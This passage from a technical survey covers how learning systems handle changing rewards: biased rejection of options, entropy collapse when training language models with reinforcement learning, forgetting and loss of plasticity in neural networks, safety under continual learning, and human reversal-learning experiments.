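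Suppose a coding assistant tests 100 new kinds of suggestion against a familiar kind that users accept 50% of the time. Users would accept each new kind 60% of the time, but the assistant doesn't know this. It tries each one three times and drops it if users accept it once or not at all. On average, it drops 35 kinds, with a mean estimated acceptance rate of 27%, and keeps 65, with a mean estimated rate of 78%.

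At this point, the mean of all 100 estimates is 60%, which is correct. As the assistant continues to use the 65 suggestions it kept, their estimates fall towards 60%, while the other 35 stay at 27%. The overall mean drops to about 48%, so the assistant underestimates the new suggestions as a group. More experience has made its average estimate less accurate, because it collects new evidence only on suggestions it had overestimated.

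The learner would never have dropped a new option that earned exactly 0.6 every time. Variation in results causes early rejection, so a learner that doesn't dislike risk can still end up avoiding risky options. Denrell and March offer this as an explanation for behaviour in people and organisations that others attribute to risk aversion or an unwillingness to change. In simple choice tasks, language models can also fail to re-check options they have rejected.

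The bias remains even if a learner tries a disliked option less often instead of dropping it, a case to which Denrell extends the theory. In the example with A and B, the fixed share of random tries eventually corrects an underestimate, but at one try in 40 steps this takes far longer than correcting an overestimate of the system's favourite.

Simulations suggest that occasionally trying other options can make a large difference. Posen and Levinthal gave simulated organisations ten options with fixed, unknown success rates that averaged 50%. After 500 rounds, organisations that always took the option with the highest estimated success rate were choosing the best one 39% of the time, compared with 63% for those that chose at random in 10% of rounds.

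In *Pack Light on the Move*, LiCalzi and Marchiori (2014) repeated the simulation and measured the share of options that the learners had tried fewer than 15 times. With softmax and a moderate τ of 0.5, the share was 79% after 500 rounds and still 67% after 5,000. Many of these options were rightly neglected, but LiCalzi and Marchiori note that softmax tends at first to ignore any option that fails on its first few tries, however good it is.

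### Why faster change can call for less exploring

Posen and Levinthal argue that a system often should not explore more when its environment changes more, because what it learns by exploring then stays useful for less time.

The simulation also included random shocks. Each shock redrew the success rate of each option with a probability of one half, and the chance of a shock ranged from zero to 32% per round. When shocks were very rare, the best amount of exploration was higher than in a stable world. Over most of the range, it fell as shocks became more frequent. Frequent shocks made old knowledge less valuable, so exploring meant giving up less, but they also made new knowledge go out of date sooner. When shocks were very frequent, the choice of τ made little difference because almost nothing learned stayed true for long.

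Posen and Levinthal's business example is the car industry after 2007, when oil prices rose sharply. General Motors moved resources into the electric Volt, while Ford put more effort into refining existing engines and small cars. By the time the Volt reached the market in 2010, oil was cheaper and buyers had less money. Two companies are too few to prove the point, and they concede that later increases in fuel prices might still make the investment in the Volt worthwhile.

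LiCalzi and Marchiori object that the simulated learners averaged all their past results, so results from before a shock counted as much as later ones. They built two learners that check for change. Once a learner has tried an option at least 30 times, it compares the older half of the results with the newer half, and the bigger the difference, the more likely it is to discard the older half. The second learner also resets its estimate to 50% for every option it hasn't tried since the last such reset.

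With these learners and a run of 5,000 rounds, the best τ fell steadily as shocks became more frequent, without the initial rise. This supports Posen and Levinthal's main claim for learners better suited to change. But it doesn't mean that a system should stop checking neglected options. The second learner needs less random exploration because it has its own trigger for going back to them.

Returning to neglected options also improved results. In a stable world, the original learner with τ at 0.5 averaged 0.61 per round over the long run, on a scale where 1 is constant success and 0 is random choice. With a shock once in 200 rounds, its average fell to about 0.2. Both forgetful learners did consistently better than the original whenever there were shocks, and the one that also reset neglected options did best in the long run.

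The type of change matters as well as its speed. In these simulations, a shock is as likely to hit the favourite option as any other. Because the favourite usually has a higher reward than average, redrawing its reward usually lowers it, and the learner notices the drop. In the example with A and B, the favourite stays the same and only the neglected option improves, so there is no drop for the learner to notice.

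Posen and Levinthal also tested shocks that raised payoffs on average. The learners saw their favourite option doing better and became more attached to it, without noticing that the others had improved too. Posen and Levinthal call this an "inaction bias", and the best amount of exploration rose to compensate. A coding assistant whose underlying tools keep improving faces the same problem, because an approach that failed last year may work well now.

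Exploring is therefore most valuable when neglected options tend to improve and stay improved for much longer than the system needs to detect the change, and least valuable when payoffs soon reverse. If B's improvement lasted only 400 steps, a system with a 5% random share would usually still be gathering evidence when the improvement ended. *Adaptation and inertia in dynamic environments* (2015) similarly distinguishes between the size, frequency and direction of change, and finds that frequent changes of direction make exploration less valuable.

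A team that doesn't know which case it faces can find out by sending a small random sample of requests to neglected options and measuring how often those options improve and how long the improvements last.

### How language models lose their randomness

A language model has no separate setting that makes it explore. It picks each token at random from a probability distribution, so it tries alternatives only if training has left them a reasonable probability. Researchers measure the spread of this distribution by its entropy,

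H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the possible next tokens. With natural logarithms, two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while a 99% token and a 1% token give 0.06. At zero, the model always produces the same output.

Reinforcement tends to lower entropy. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on maths and coding problems that a program could check. Without measures to preserve it, entropy fell sharply at the start and then declined to near zero, which they call entropy collapse. On average, 73% of the loss in entropy and 76% of the gain in performance came in the first 200 of 2,400 training steps.

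They found that one curve with two fitted constants, a and b, described the relation between a model's performance R and its entropy:

R = −a·e^H + b

Suppose that a is 0.2 and b is 0.7. On the curve, accuracy is 16% when entropy is 1, 37% when it is 0.5, and at its maximum of b − a, or 50%, when it is zero. For one family of models, Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps and predicted performance over the next 200 with a typical error of about one percentage point.

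The close fit doesn't prove that lost entropy causes the plateau. Both quantities change quickly at first and then level off, so a smooth curve could link them even if something else limited performance. Cui and colleagues also caution that the relation may not be universal, because other groups saw different patterns with other models or with data from other policies.

Their account of why entropy falls is more general. For a small update, the change in entropy is approximately

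ΔH ≈ −Cov(log p, Δz)

where Δz is the change in a token's logit, the raw score that the model converts into a probability. The covariance is positive when the update raises the scores of tokens that were already likely. If a model uses one method 80% of the time and another 20%, the entropy of that choice is 0.50. Reinforcing the common method until it reaches 90% lowers entropy to 0.33, while reinforcing the rare one until it reaches 30% raises it to 0.61. A competent model's likely outputs are usually its better ones, so training mostly reinforces what the model already does.

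*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models with reinforcement learning, describes the same loop in a search agent. The agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps as it stopped exploring.

### Attempts to preserve it

Cui and colleagues found that adding a simple entropy bonus to the reward was an ineffective remedy. *STARE* (2026) notes that such methods are very sensitive to the size of the bonus, and that raising the sampling temperature, which makes the model's choices more random, only delays the collapse.

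Cui and colleagues instead limited the updates that reduce entropy most. Their Clip-Cov method leaves a small random selection of high-covariance tokens out of the update. KL-Cov penalises changes to the probabilities of the tokens with the highest covariance. The group's results page, verl's *Recipe* (2025), compares both methods with GRPO and "clip-higher". GRPO is a common training method that scores each answer against others to the same problem, and clip-higher lets rare tokens gain probability faster.

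| Method | Average score, 7 billion parameters | Average score, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| Clip-higher | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

Once the baseline's entropy had levelled off, KL-Cov's stayed more than ten times as high. But in experiments for *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025), performance was best when entropy stayed in a stable range, and suffered when it collapsed or grew too large. A model that is too random rarely produces a successful answer, which leaves training with little to reinforce.

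Keeping entropy in that range is still difficult. *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026) argues that existing methods respond too slowly for developers to set the entropy curve, though they can monitor it. Some evidence also weighs against treating entropy as a goal at all. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) cites work in which performance improved when researchers minimised entropy.

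A later paper, *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (Yu, Li and Wu, 2026), helps explain the conflict. It compared six training methods, including Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The methods' ranking by entropy didn't match their ranking by accuracy. One method, GTPO, drove entropy close to zero early on, yet accuracy on a set of maths problems rose from 48.6% to 61.0% for the smaller model and from 36.0% to 71.0% for the larger one.

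The loss appeared when the models had many attempts. The chance that at least one of 64 answers was correct fell from 92.8% to 85.6% for the smaller GTPO model and from 94.8% to 89.6% for the larger one. Yu and colleagues also sorted correct solutions by strategy. Every trained model they could assess had a narrower range of correct strategies than before training. The models kept between 83.7% and 99.9% of their original range, and the GTPO models kept the least.

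A single entropy figure can't show whether a model still tries other options, because it mixes different kinds of uncertainty. Yu and colleagues found that failed answers generally had higher entropy than successful ones, so a model can have high entropy simply because it is unsure how to solve the problems it gets wrong. Their results come from one training run per method and model size, and the link between breadth and success over 64 attempts rests on only five or six methods at each size.

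None of these experiments changed the payoffs during training, so they don't show that a model with low entropy adapts badly to such a change. But a live-updating system might need the lost strategies if its usual method stopped working, and it can't reinforce a strategy it no longer tries. The loss may be greatest on the tasks the system does most often. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that entropy fell faster on prompts from the training domain than on others, and that models with a more severe collapse were worse calibrated, meaning their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

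The remedies can fail too. In the comparison by Yu and colleagues, the accuracy of the larger model trained with Clip-Cov dropped from 60.8% to 0.2% within 400 steps and never recovered. Its answers grew until they reached the length limit, and the share that contained a final answer in the required form fell from 95.2% to 1.0%. Training then had almost no successful attempts to reinforce.

A team that updates a language model from live feedback should therefore track answer length and the share of failed attempts as well as entropy. After every update, it can also sample several answers (for example, 64) to each of a fixed set of requests and count the distinct approaches that work. If that number falls while accuracy on single answers rises, the model is improving at its current tasks by narrowing the range of approaches it uses.

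## Keeping a neural network able to learn without losing old skills

A system that explores enough will notice when an old way of working becomes useful again, but by then its neural network may no longer do it well. Forgetting happens when updates for new conditions overwrite weights that served the old ones, so the system fails again when an old condition returns. Loss of plasticity is a separate problem in which long training leaves a network less able to learn anything new. A table of values has neither problem, because correcting one entry doesn't change the others, and entries remain just as easy to correct after many updates.

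### Why shared weights cause forgetting

Suppose a small model estimates how often programmers accept suggested comments. It adds a weight w, shared by all programming languages, to a separate weight for each language (p for Python and g for Go). At first w is 0.4 and p and g are 0, so it correctly estimates 0.4 for both languages. The acceptance rate in Python then rises to 0.8, and for a month all the feedback comes from Python programmers. Each correction changes w and p equally, so both rise by 0.2. The estimate for Python is now correct, but the estimate for Go has risen to 0.6, even though Go's acceptance rate is still 0.4.

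If the next month's feedback all comes from Go programmers, training lowers w and g by 0.1 each. This corrects the estimate for Go but lowers the one for Python to 0.7. The error halves each time the feedback switches languages again, because this model has enough weights to fit both. With mixed feedback, the model would have learned both estimates without these repeated errors. A large network shares far more weights between far more conditions, and a long run of updates for one condition can undo much of what it learned about another.

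Unlike the deliberate discounting of old rewards, forgetting in a network also removes knowledge that is still correct.

### Why a network can stop learning

A neural network is made of layers of units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs. In one common design, a unit outputs this sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. If training pushes the sum below zero for every input, the unit always outputs zero. A small change to its weights then does not affect the network's output, so training stops changing those weights. According to *SingularClip* (2026), the share of such dormant units tends to grow when the training data keep changing.

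Weights also tend to grow during training. Many networks rescale the signals between layers, so doubling all the weights leaves the output the same but halves each correction. A fixed learning rate therefore has less and less effect as the weights grow.

The units in a layer can also come to respond to the same patterns. If a hundred units carry the same signal, they give later layers no more information than one unit would, and a new task may require a distinction that none of them makes.

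The best-known demonstration is in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2023), which appeared in *Nature* in 2024 as *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. The researchers turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a sequence of 2,000 tasks. In each task, a network used 600 pictures of each of two kinds of object to learn to tell them apart, and then classified 200 new pictures of the same two kinds. The next task used a different pair.

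The network's accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a simple linear model achieves. Forgetting can't explain this drop, because each test covered only what the network had just learned. The highest of the three learning rates plotted did best on the first two tasks but later fell below the linear model, so a short trial would have favoured a setting that failed in the long run.

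Their remedy, continual backpropagation, assigns new small random weights to a small fraction of the network's least useful units after every training example. Standard training assigns random weights only once, before training starts. Resetting these units does little damage because they contribute little, and they can then learn to respond to something new. The method kept the network able to learn throughout the experiments.

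Dohare and colleagues conclude in the *Nature* paper that lasting learning needs a random component as well as gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting weights. This conclusion looks too strong given other evidence. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (Lyle et al., 2024) found that networks lose the ability to learn for several independent reasons, so fixing one was not always enough. But combining layer normalisation, which rescales signals, with weight decay, which shrinks weights, was highly effective on a range of changing tasks, including video games.

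Teams also need to test remedies in the setting where they will be used. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) found that several methods developed for other settings failed in on-policy reinforcement learning, and some did worse than no remedy.

### Loss of plasticity in language models

Larger models seem to lose plasticity later. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on a repeating cycle of eight languages, with 5 billion tokens of each in turn. After each cycle, they trained a temporary copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese, which was not in the cycle, and measured how quickly its predictions improved.

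The two smallest models became slower at learning Vietnamese straight after the first cycle. A model with 83 million parameters kept improving until the seventh, because practice with other languages helped at first. All the models eventually got worse. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues fitted a curve to the point where the decline began,

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

where T is the number of 5-billion-token blocks and P is the number of parameters, excluding those that represent individual tokens. For a model with a billion parameters, the curve predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion, after about 9 trillion. Making the model seven times as large therefore delays the decline only about fivefold.

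These predictions go far beyond the sizes tested, and the measured effects were small. The 314-million-parameter model's score on the Vietnamese test improved by at most about 1.5%, and the curve marks when such gains start to reverse, not when a model becomes useless. The models also learned by predicting text, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly reinforcement learning from live feedback would have the same effect. Smaller models trained on all eight languages mixed together declined too, so avoiding abrupt changes in the data doesn't fully prevent the problem.

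Neither the share of dormant units nor the average weight size was a reliable warning sign of lost plasticity. In a model with 53 million parameters, more than 95% of the units in one layer were dormant. The 12-million-parameter model lost more plasticity, but its share of dormant units stopped rising after the fifth cycle while its learning kept getting worse.

### Why reinforcement may forget less than imitation

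Supervised fine-tuning updates a language model by training it to reproduce answers that people or another model supplied. On-policy reinforcement learning instead uses answers the current model generates. In the experiments in *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025), reinforcement learning preserved old skills better than supervised fine-tuning did.

Researchers compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning by training a 3-billion-parameter language model on maths, science questions or tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. They made dozens of versions with different settings so that they could compare the two methods at equal success on the new task. Reinforcement learning left scores on tests of older, unrelated skills almost unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. In maths, even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp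 drop in those scores.

Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves the model's answers on the new task. They measure this with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π₀‖π) = Σ π₀(y) log [π₀(y)/π(y)]

where π₀(y) is the original model's probability of giving answer y, π(y) is the trained model's, and the sum covers all possible answers. The result is zero if the two models behave identically. In this invented example, answers A and B are both correct, but the supplied examples mostly use B.

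| Model | Answer A | Answer B | Wrong answer | KL from original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 10% | 30% | 0 |
| After reinforcement | 84% | 14% | 2% | 0.58 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 84% | 2% | 1.47 |

Both trained models answer correctly 98% of the time. Reinforcement learning scaled up the probability of the correct answers the model already gave, while supervised fine-tuning also replaced the model's usual answer with a rarer one.

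To test the explanation, Shenfeld and colleagues took a small network that could already recognise digits and clothing and trained it to tell even digits from odd ones. KL on the digits accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for 34% to 58%. They also calculated which correct labels would keep KL as low as possible. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the advantage of reinforcement learning comes from staying close to the original behaviour, which it happens to encourage.

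In the language models, KL accounted for 71% of the variation. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain how a larger KL damages old skills and didn't test the largest models or online methods that learn from off-policy data. The lack of off-policy tests matters for live systems, where feedback on an old version may arrive after a new one is in use.

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning in models with up to 8 billion parameters. They attributed the advantage to on-policy data, which the model generates itself as it trains. Supervised fine-tuning forgot much less when the model generated new examples at the start of each pass through the data, but using examples from the initial model alone was not enough. Slightly outdated data may therefore keep most of the benefit.

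KL divergence predicts forgetting less reliably than the first results suggested. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that forgetting rose with KL on one dataset but often fell as KL rose on another, although each comparison used only six models.

### When reinforcement forgets too

Harder tests show that reinforcement learning is not enough to prevent forgetting. In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier studies often used old datasets, which the models may have seen during their original training. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model that handles images and text on five recent tasks in turn: medical questions, navigation, maths, puzzles and financial charts.

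| Training method | Average accuracy just after learning each task | Average accuracy after all five |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% |
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GSPO, a related reinforcement method | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO, Luo and colleagues' method | 69.7% | 67.3% |

Both standard reinforcement learning methods caused less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, but scores still fell by an average of 11 and 14 points. These averages include the last task, which the model had no time to forget, so the average loss on the other four was larger.

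A common safeguard penalises the model for moving away from its earlier answers, measured by KL divergence on the current task. Luo and colleagues found that this penalty slowed new learning without reliably preventing forgetting. If the current task is answering questions about financial charts, the model's answers there can stay nearly the same while its answers about navigation change. Protecting the navigation skill would require applying the penalty to navigation questions, which the team may no longer have.

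CPO works without old data. After each task, it marks the weights that moved most during training and penalises later changes to them. When Luo and colleagues instead protected the same number of randomly chosen weights, final accuracy was only 56.2%. This is compatible with the finding that total weight movement predicts forgetting poorly, because forgetting may depend on which weights move.

*Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found that robot models forgot little when training combined a large pretrained model, on-policy reinforcement learning, and LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Removing any one of the three caused severe forgetting.

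### Remembering safety rules

A system that forgets may also stop following safety rules. Coursey, Diaz-Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments*, tested this in three simulations:

- A two-legged "cheetah" had to run without exceeding a speed limit, while losing and regaining a front or back leg.
- A four-legged "ant" had a similar limit and lost both front or both back legs.
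- A robot arm had to close a tap, push a button and close a drawer without tipping over a coffee mug.

Each condition came back later. The researchers compared eight methods, starting with PPO, a standard reinforcement algorithm. Three methods (CPO, PPO-Lag and CPPO-PID) added safety constraints, and two aimed to prevent forgetting. One of these replayed old experience, and the other used elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which minimises

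L(θ) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L is the loss on the current task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i after an earlier task, and Fᵢ estimates how much the behaviour learned on that earlier task depends on weight i. A higher λ protects old behaviour more strongly.

The last two methods, Safe EWC and CF-EWC, were new combinations. Safe EWC subtracts five times the safety cost from the reward. CF-EWC gives less protection to weights associated with unsafe behaviour, but it didn't reliably reduce violations.

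The table shows five of the methods. Forgetting is the drop in performance when a task returns, as a share of the range between initial and final performance. The figures for resource use are comparable only within a column.

| Method | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: safety cost | Arm: success rate | Arm: forgetting | Arm: safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.24 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.44 | 112,210 |
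| CPO | 0.59 | 496 | 85% | 0.56 | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 0.24 | 577 | 1% | −0.62 | 18,057 |
| PPO with EWC | 0.24 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.37 | 130,253 |
| Safe EWC | 0.18 | 393 | 14% | 0.07 | 25,014 |

Coursey and colleagues conclude that existing methods generally fail to satisfy safety constraints and avoid forgetting at the same time. The arm results support this most clearly. Safe EWC appears to forget little on the arm, but it had rarely learned the tasks. Safety and avoiding forgetting conflicted less for the cheetah, where CPPO-PID cut the safety cost by 92% and forgot no more than PPO, although it earned less reward.

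When the arm's task changed from the tap to the button, CPO's safety violations jumped, although the rule about the mug had not changed. They jumped again when the button task returned. An average over the whole run would hide these jumps.

The study told the agents when tasks changed, which gave them an advantage. It also treated safety as a cost to keep low on average, so it doesn't show that any of the methods is suitable where a single violation is unacceptable. Each result comes from five runs, and costs varied widely between runs.

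### Choosing a protection

Replaying old data is the most direct protection against forgetting, but it requires storage and permission to keep the data. In Coursey and colleagues' larger environments, replay ran out of memory. Replay is also harder with on-policy training, which uses the current model's own answers, because the stored answers came from an earlier version. A team can have the current model answer old requests and train on the new answers, but the original users won't be there to rate them, so the team needs automated tests or a reward model to score them.

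Penalties on change need less storage, but they can block useful learning. *On the Plasticity and Stability for Post-Training Large Language Models* (2026) reports that updates for learning new things and updates for staying close to the old model can partly cancel out. With elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the total penalty also grows with each task, so a system that protects everything it has learned may eventually be unable to adapt.

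Resetting little-used units preserves a network's ability to learn, but a unit that was rarely used recently may still be needed. In a network that forecasts demand, for example, a unit that matters only in winter may look useless in July. A team that uses resets should test the new version on seasonal and rare conditions before releasing it.

Separate modules avoid much of the conflict between learning new skills and keeping old ones. A team can freeze the main network and train a small LoRA module for each condition. For a layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, a typical module might have 128,000 weights, compared with 16 million in the layer itself. New training can't overwrite the frozen weights or the other modules. However, the system must detect which condition applies, and an improvement in one module doesn't help the others.

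### Measuring each failure

To detect forgetting, a team needs a fixed set of tests for each old condition. It should run every test on each new version and compare each score with the one from just after the system learned that condition. The tests should cover safety as well as skill, because *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a model on maths can erase its safety guardrails. For systems that act in the world, the team should separately count violations in the first steps after each change.

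Detecting loss of plasticity requires testing how well the network learns. The team can train copies of the current version and an earlier one on the same unfamiliar task, with the same amount of data, and compare how quickly they improve. Recent training can distort the result. In the language experiment, models learned Vietnamese better just after English than just after Japanese. The team should therefore repeat the test with several tasks and compare versions that were recently trained on similar kinds of work.

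If a model solved 80% of winter requests in March but solves only 60% when winter returns, and the requests haven't changed, it has forgotten part of that skill. If the March version can learn an unfamiliar task to 75% accuracy from 1,000 examples and the current version reaches only 65% from the same examples, the model has probably lost plasticity too. Replaying winter requests may restore the lost skill, but it won't necessarily make the network learn faster.

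## How people and organisations respond when payoffs change

People also have to learn from rewards that change, and psychologists can control those changes precisely. Their main tool is the reversal learning task, in which a person repeatedly chooses between two options and the better one becomes the worse one without warning. Psychologists use it to test whether people learn faster when payoffs change often, and to measure how long they keep choosing an option after it has become the worse one.

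### Learning rates in stable and volatile conditions

In the best-known experiment, reported in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007), eighteen people chose between a blue and a green rectangle. Only one colour was correct in each trial, and participants could see in advance how many points each colour would win them if it was correct. In the stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75% of the time. In the volatile phase of 170 trials, one colour was correct 80% of the time, and the favoured colour switched every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants started with the volatile phase.

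The researchers fitted the simple update rule to each person's choices in the later part of each phase. Learning rates were higher in the volatile phase, so participants gave a new outcome more weight when it was more likely to signal a real change.

The study compared this behaviour with a Bayesian learner, a statistical model that estimates both the current chance that blue is correct and how often that chance changes. After 120 stable trials, the model gave a high probability that the chance was 75% and would stay there. Fifteen trials after the chance dropped to 20%, the model's estimates did not yet clearly indicate a change. After another 25 trials, its estimate of the chance had moved to the new value. Its estimate of how often the chance changes had also risen, so it would have adjusted faster to the next change. The participants' average learning rates were close to the model's in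 both phases.

The evidence is weaker than this close match suggests. In a table by Behrens and colleagues, the Bayesian model correctly predicted 87% of choices without any fitted learning rates. The simple rule predicted 86% with a separate learning rate for each phase and 85% with one rate per person. Most choices therefore look the same whether or not the learning rate changes. In a second experiment, 18 people did a shorter version of the task in a brain scanner, and the difference in learning rates was only a trend.

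Several later experiments found a difference in the same direction. *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* reports average learning rates of 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility. The last two outcomes carry 63% of the weight in the estimate at a rate of 0.39, and 94% at 0.75. *Affective bias as a rational response* reports that people adjusted to wins and losses separately, learning faster from whichever was more volatile.

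Even when people learn faster in response to change, they still make worse choices than they do in stable conditions. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward*, participants' learning rates adapted, but they chose the option with the higher expected value 73% of the time in a volatile environment, compared with 82% in a stable one.

People can also keep different learning rates for different places. Simoens, Verguts and Braem (2024), in *Learning environment-specific learning rates*, had participants gamble in two imaginary casinos, each with two slot machines. In the stable casino, one machine paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%. In the volatile casino, the figures were 90% and 10%, and the machines swapped odds every 16 to 24 visits. A random draw decided which casino came next, so half of all stays in a casino lasted only one trial.

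This design separates two explanations that earlier experiments could not. When all the volatile trials come together, people might learn faster simply because of a recent run of surprises. Here, recent surprises came from both casinos, but participants still used higher learning rates in the volatile one. The estimated probability that the rates were higher there was about 96% in the first experiment (36 people) and over 99% in the second (51 people). In a third experiment, the researchers secretly made the two casinos equally volatile, and traces of the earlier difference in learning rates remained. Participants had apparently learned to associate each casino with its own learning rate.

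Remembering a learning rate saves time when a familiar setting returns, but the remembered rate can be wrong if the setting has since become more or less stable.

### Why some experiments find the opposite

Lloyd, McKay and Furl (2025), in *Stochastic decisions support optimal foraging of volatile environments*, expected people to learn faster in a volatile environment but found that they learned more slowly. Their 181 participants, about half of them aged 16 or 17, picked apples in two virtual orchards for seven minutes each. Each harvest from a tree yielded fewer apples than the last, but moving to a new tree took six seconds. In the stable orchard, a new tree yielded about 10 apples at first, and the yield fell by about 12% with each harvest. The volatile orchard switched every 30 decisions between rich trees, whose yield started at 13 apples and fell slowly, and poor trees, whose yield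 started at 7 and fell quickly.

In simulations, a higher learning rate earned more apples in the volatile orchard, but participants used a lower one. They also chose more randomly there, which did earn more apples in the simulations. People who increased their randomness more tended to collect more apples, but the correlation was only 0.19, so this accounted for about 4% of the variation between people.

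The results conflict partly because the learning rate describes how quickly participants update a different estimate in each task. With coloured rectangles, they estimate the chance that a given colour is correct. In the orchard, they estimate the average number of apples per second across all trees, and leave a tree when it is likely to yield less than this average. They can therefore respond sensibly to a poor tree without quickly changing their estimate for the whole orchard.

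Lloyd and colleagues suggest two other explanations. People may give good news more weight than bad, which would slow their learning when the orchard gets poorer, although a model with separate rates for good and bad news fitted the data less well. The estimates of learning rates may also be inaccurate, because in tests on simulated data the model did not reliably recover some of the values the researchers had put in. Apparent randomness may also be behaviour that the model fails to explain.

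A person's expectations matter as well. In *The Impact of Prior Beliefs about Volatility on Adaptive Behavior*, Bleser, Fink and colleagues (2026) played 32 people a high or low tone that predicted, with 70% accuracy, whether a target would appear on the left or the right. Each block had 80 trials, and in half the blocks the meaning of the tones reversed after trial 40. Before each block, participants read either that the rule would stay the same or that it would change once. This information was false half the time. Participants knew it could be false, but not how often.

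When participants had to predict the target's position, a false promise of stability lowered their learning rates in blocks with a reversal. A false warning of change left learning rates in stable blocks about the same but made choices more random and less accurate. When participants only had to react to the target after it appeared, the information had no significant effect in the main analyses.

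The findings on learning rates are mixed. People who expected stability started adapting to the reversal slightly earlier, though they seemed to take longer to finish. Learning rates in the prediction task were higher overall in stable blocks than in blocks with a reversal, the opposite of what Behrens and colleagues found. A single reversal is a mild form of volatility, which Bleser and colleagues note may have made differences harder to detect.

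The choice of model can also create an apparent change in learning rate. Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Individuals with anxiety and depression use atypical decision strategies*, reanalysed choices by 86 people, 32 of them patients with depression or anxiety, in a task much like the one with coloured rectangles. Their model mixes three ways of choosing:

- weighing each reward by its estimated chance
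- picking the larger possible reward and ignoring its chance
- repeating whichever choice has been most common so far

The model used the three methods in fixed proportions, with a single learning rate throughout, and reproduced the pattern that other researchers had attributed to a higher learning rate in volatile conditions. It also fitted the choices better than models with flexible learning rates, after allowing for the number of adjustable parameters. The first method made up about 50% of the mix for healthy participants and about 37% for patients, while the two groups' learning rates didn't differ significantly.

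This could happen because habit works well in a stable phase, where the most common choice is usually right, and badly after a reversal. If a model explains every choice by how fast a person learns, the estimated learning rate may change even when the person's learning hasn't.

Foucault and Meyniel (2024), in *Two Determinants of Dynamic Adaptive Learning for Magnitudes and Probabilities*, measured learning rates directly, so they didn't need a model of how people choose. They showed 96 people a new observation every 1.5 seconds and had them keep a slider at their current estimate. If the slider is at 40, the next observation is 60 and the person moves the slider to 50, the learning rate for that observation is 0.5.

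In one task, participants estimated the position of a hidden person from where snowballs landed. The person moved from time to time, and right after a move, learning rates jumped to nearly 1. In the other task, participants estimated the proportion of blue on a hidden wheel from a series of blue and yellow results. One result gives much less information about a proportion than one snowball does about a position, so learning rates rose more gradually and were still raised at the eighth observation after a change. In both tasks, the average pattern of learning rates closely followed that of an ideal statistical learner.

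These results are good evidence that people adjust their learning rates, at least when they know that changes will happen, as these participants did. They also show why an average over a whole phase can mislead. Suppose someone's learning rate is normally 0.1 but rises to 0.5 for eight trials after each change. If changes come every 20 trials, the average is 0.26, although the person never learns at that rate.

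The trial-by-trial pattern is more useful for engineers to copy, and it resembles the self-adjusting learning rates described earlier. People's response to noise is a poorer model, because Pulcu and Browning's participants did not reliably lower their learning rates when noise increased.

### Staying with what used to work

A higher learning rate doesn't guarantee that someone will change course in time. Rakow and Miler (2009), in *Doomed to repeat the successes of the past*, tested this in two experiments with ten choice problems. People chose repeatedly between two gambles, and in some problems one gamble's chance of winning changed over time. According to Konstantinidis, Harman and Gonzalez (2022), in *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments*, that chance was steady, then gradually rose or fell, then was steady again. The better gamble could therefore become the worse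 one.

Participants adapted quickly to each new problem but slowly when payoffs changed partway through a problem. They saw the results of both gambles after every choice, so a lack of information about the gamble they didn't choose can't explain the delay. Their early experience continued to influence their later choices.

Some participants also saw a summary of all previous outcomes. The summary improved their first choices, when they had little experience of their own. Later, it either made no difference or made their choices worse, even though they rightly gave it less weight over time.

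An accurate record of past payoffs can mislead. In an invented example, option A pays out 80% of the time for the first 50 trials and 20% of the time after that, while option B always pays out 50% of the time. The change is sudden to keep the arithmetic simple.

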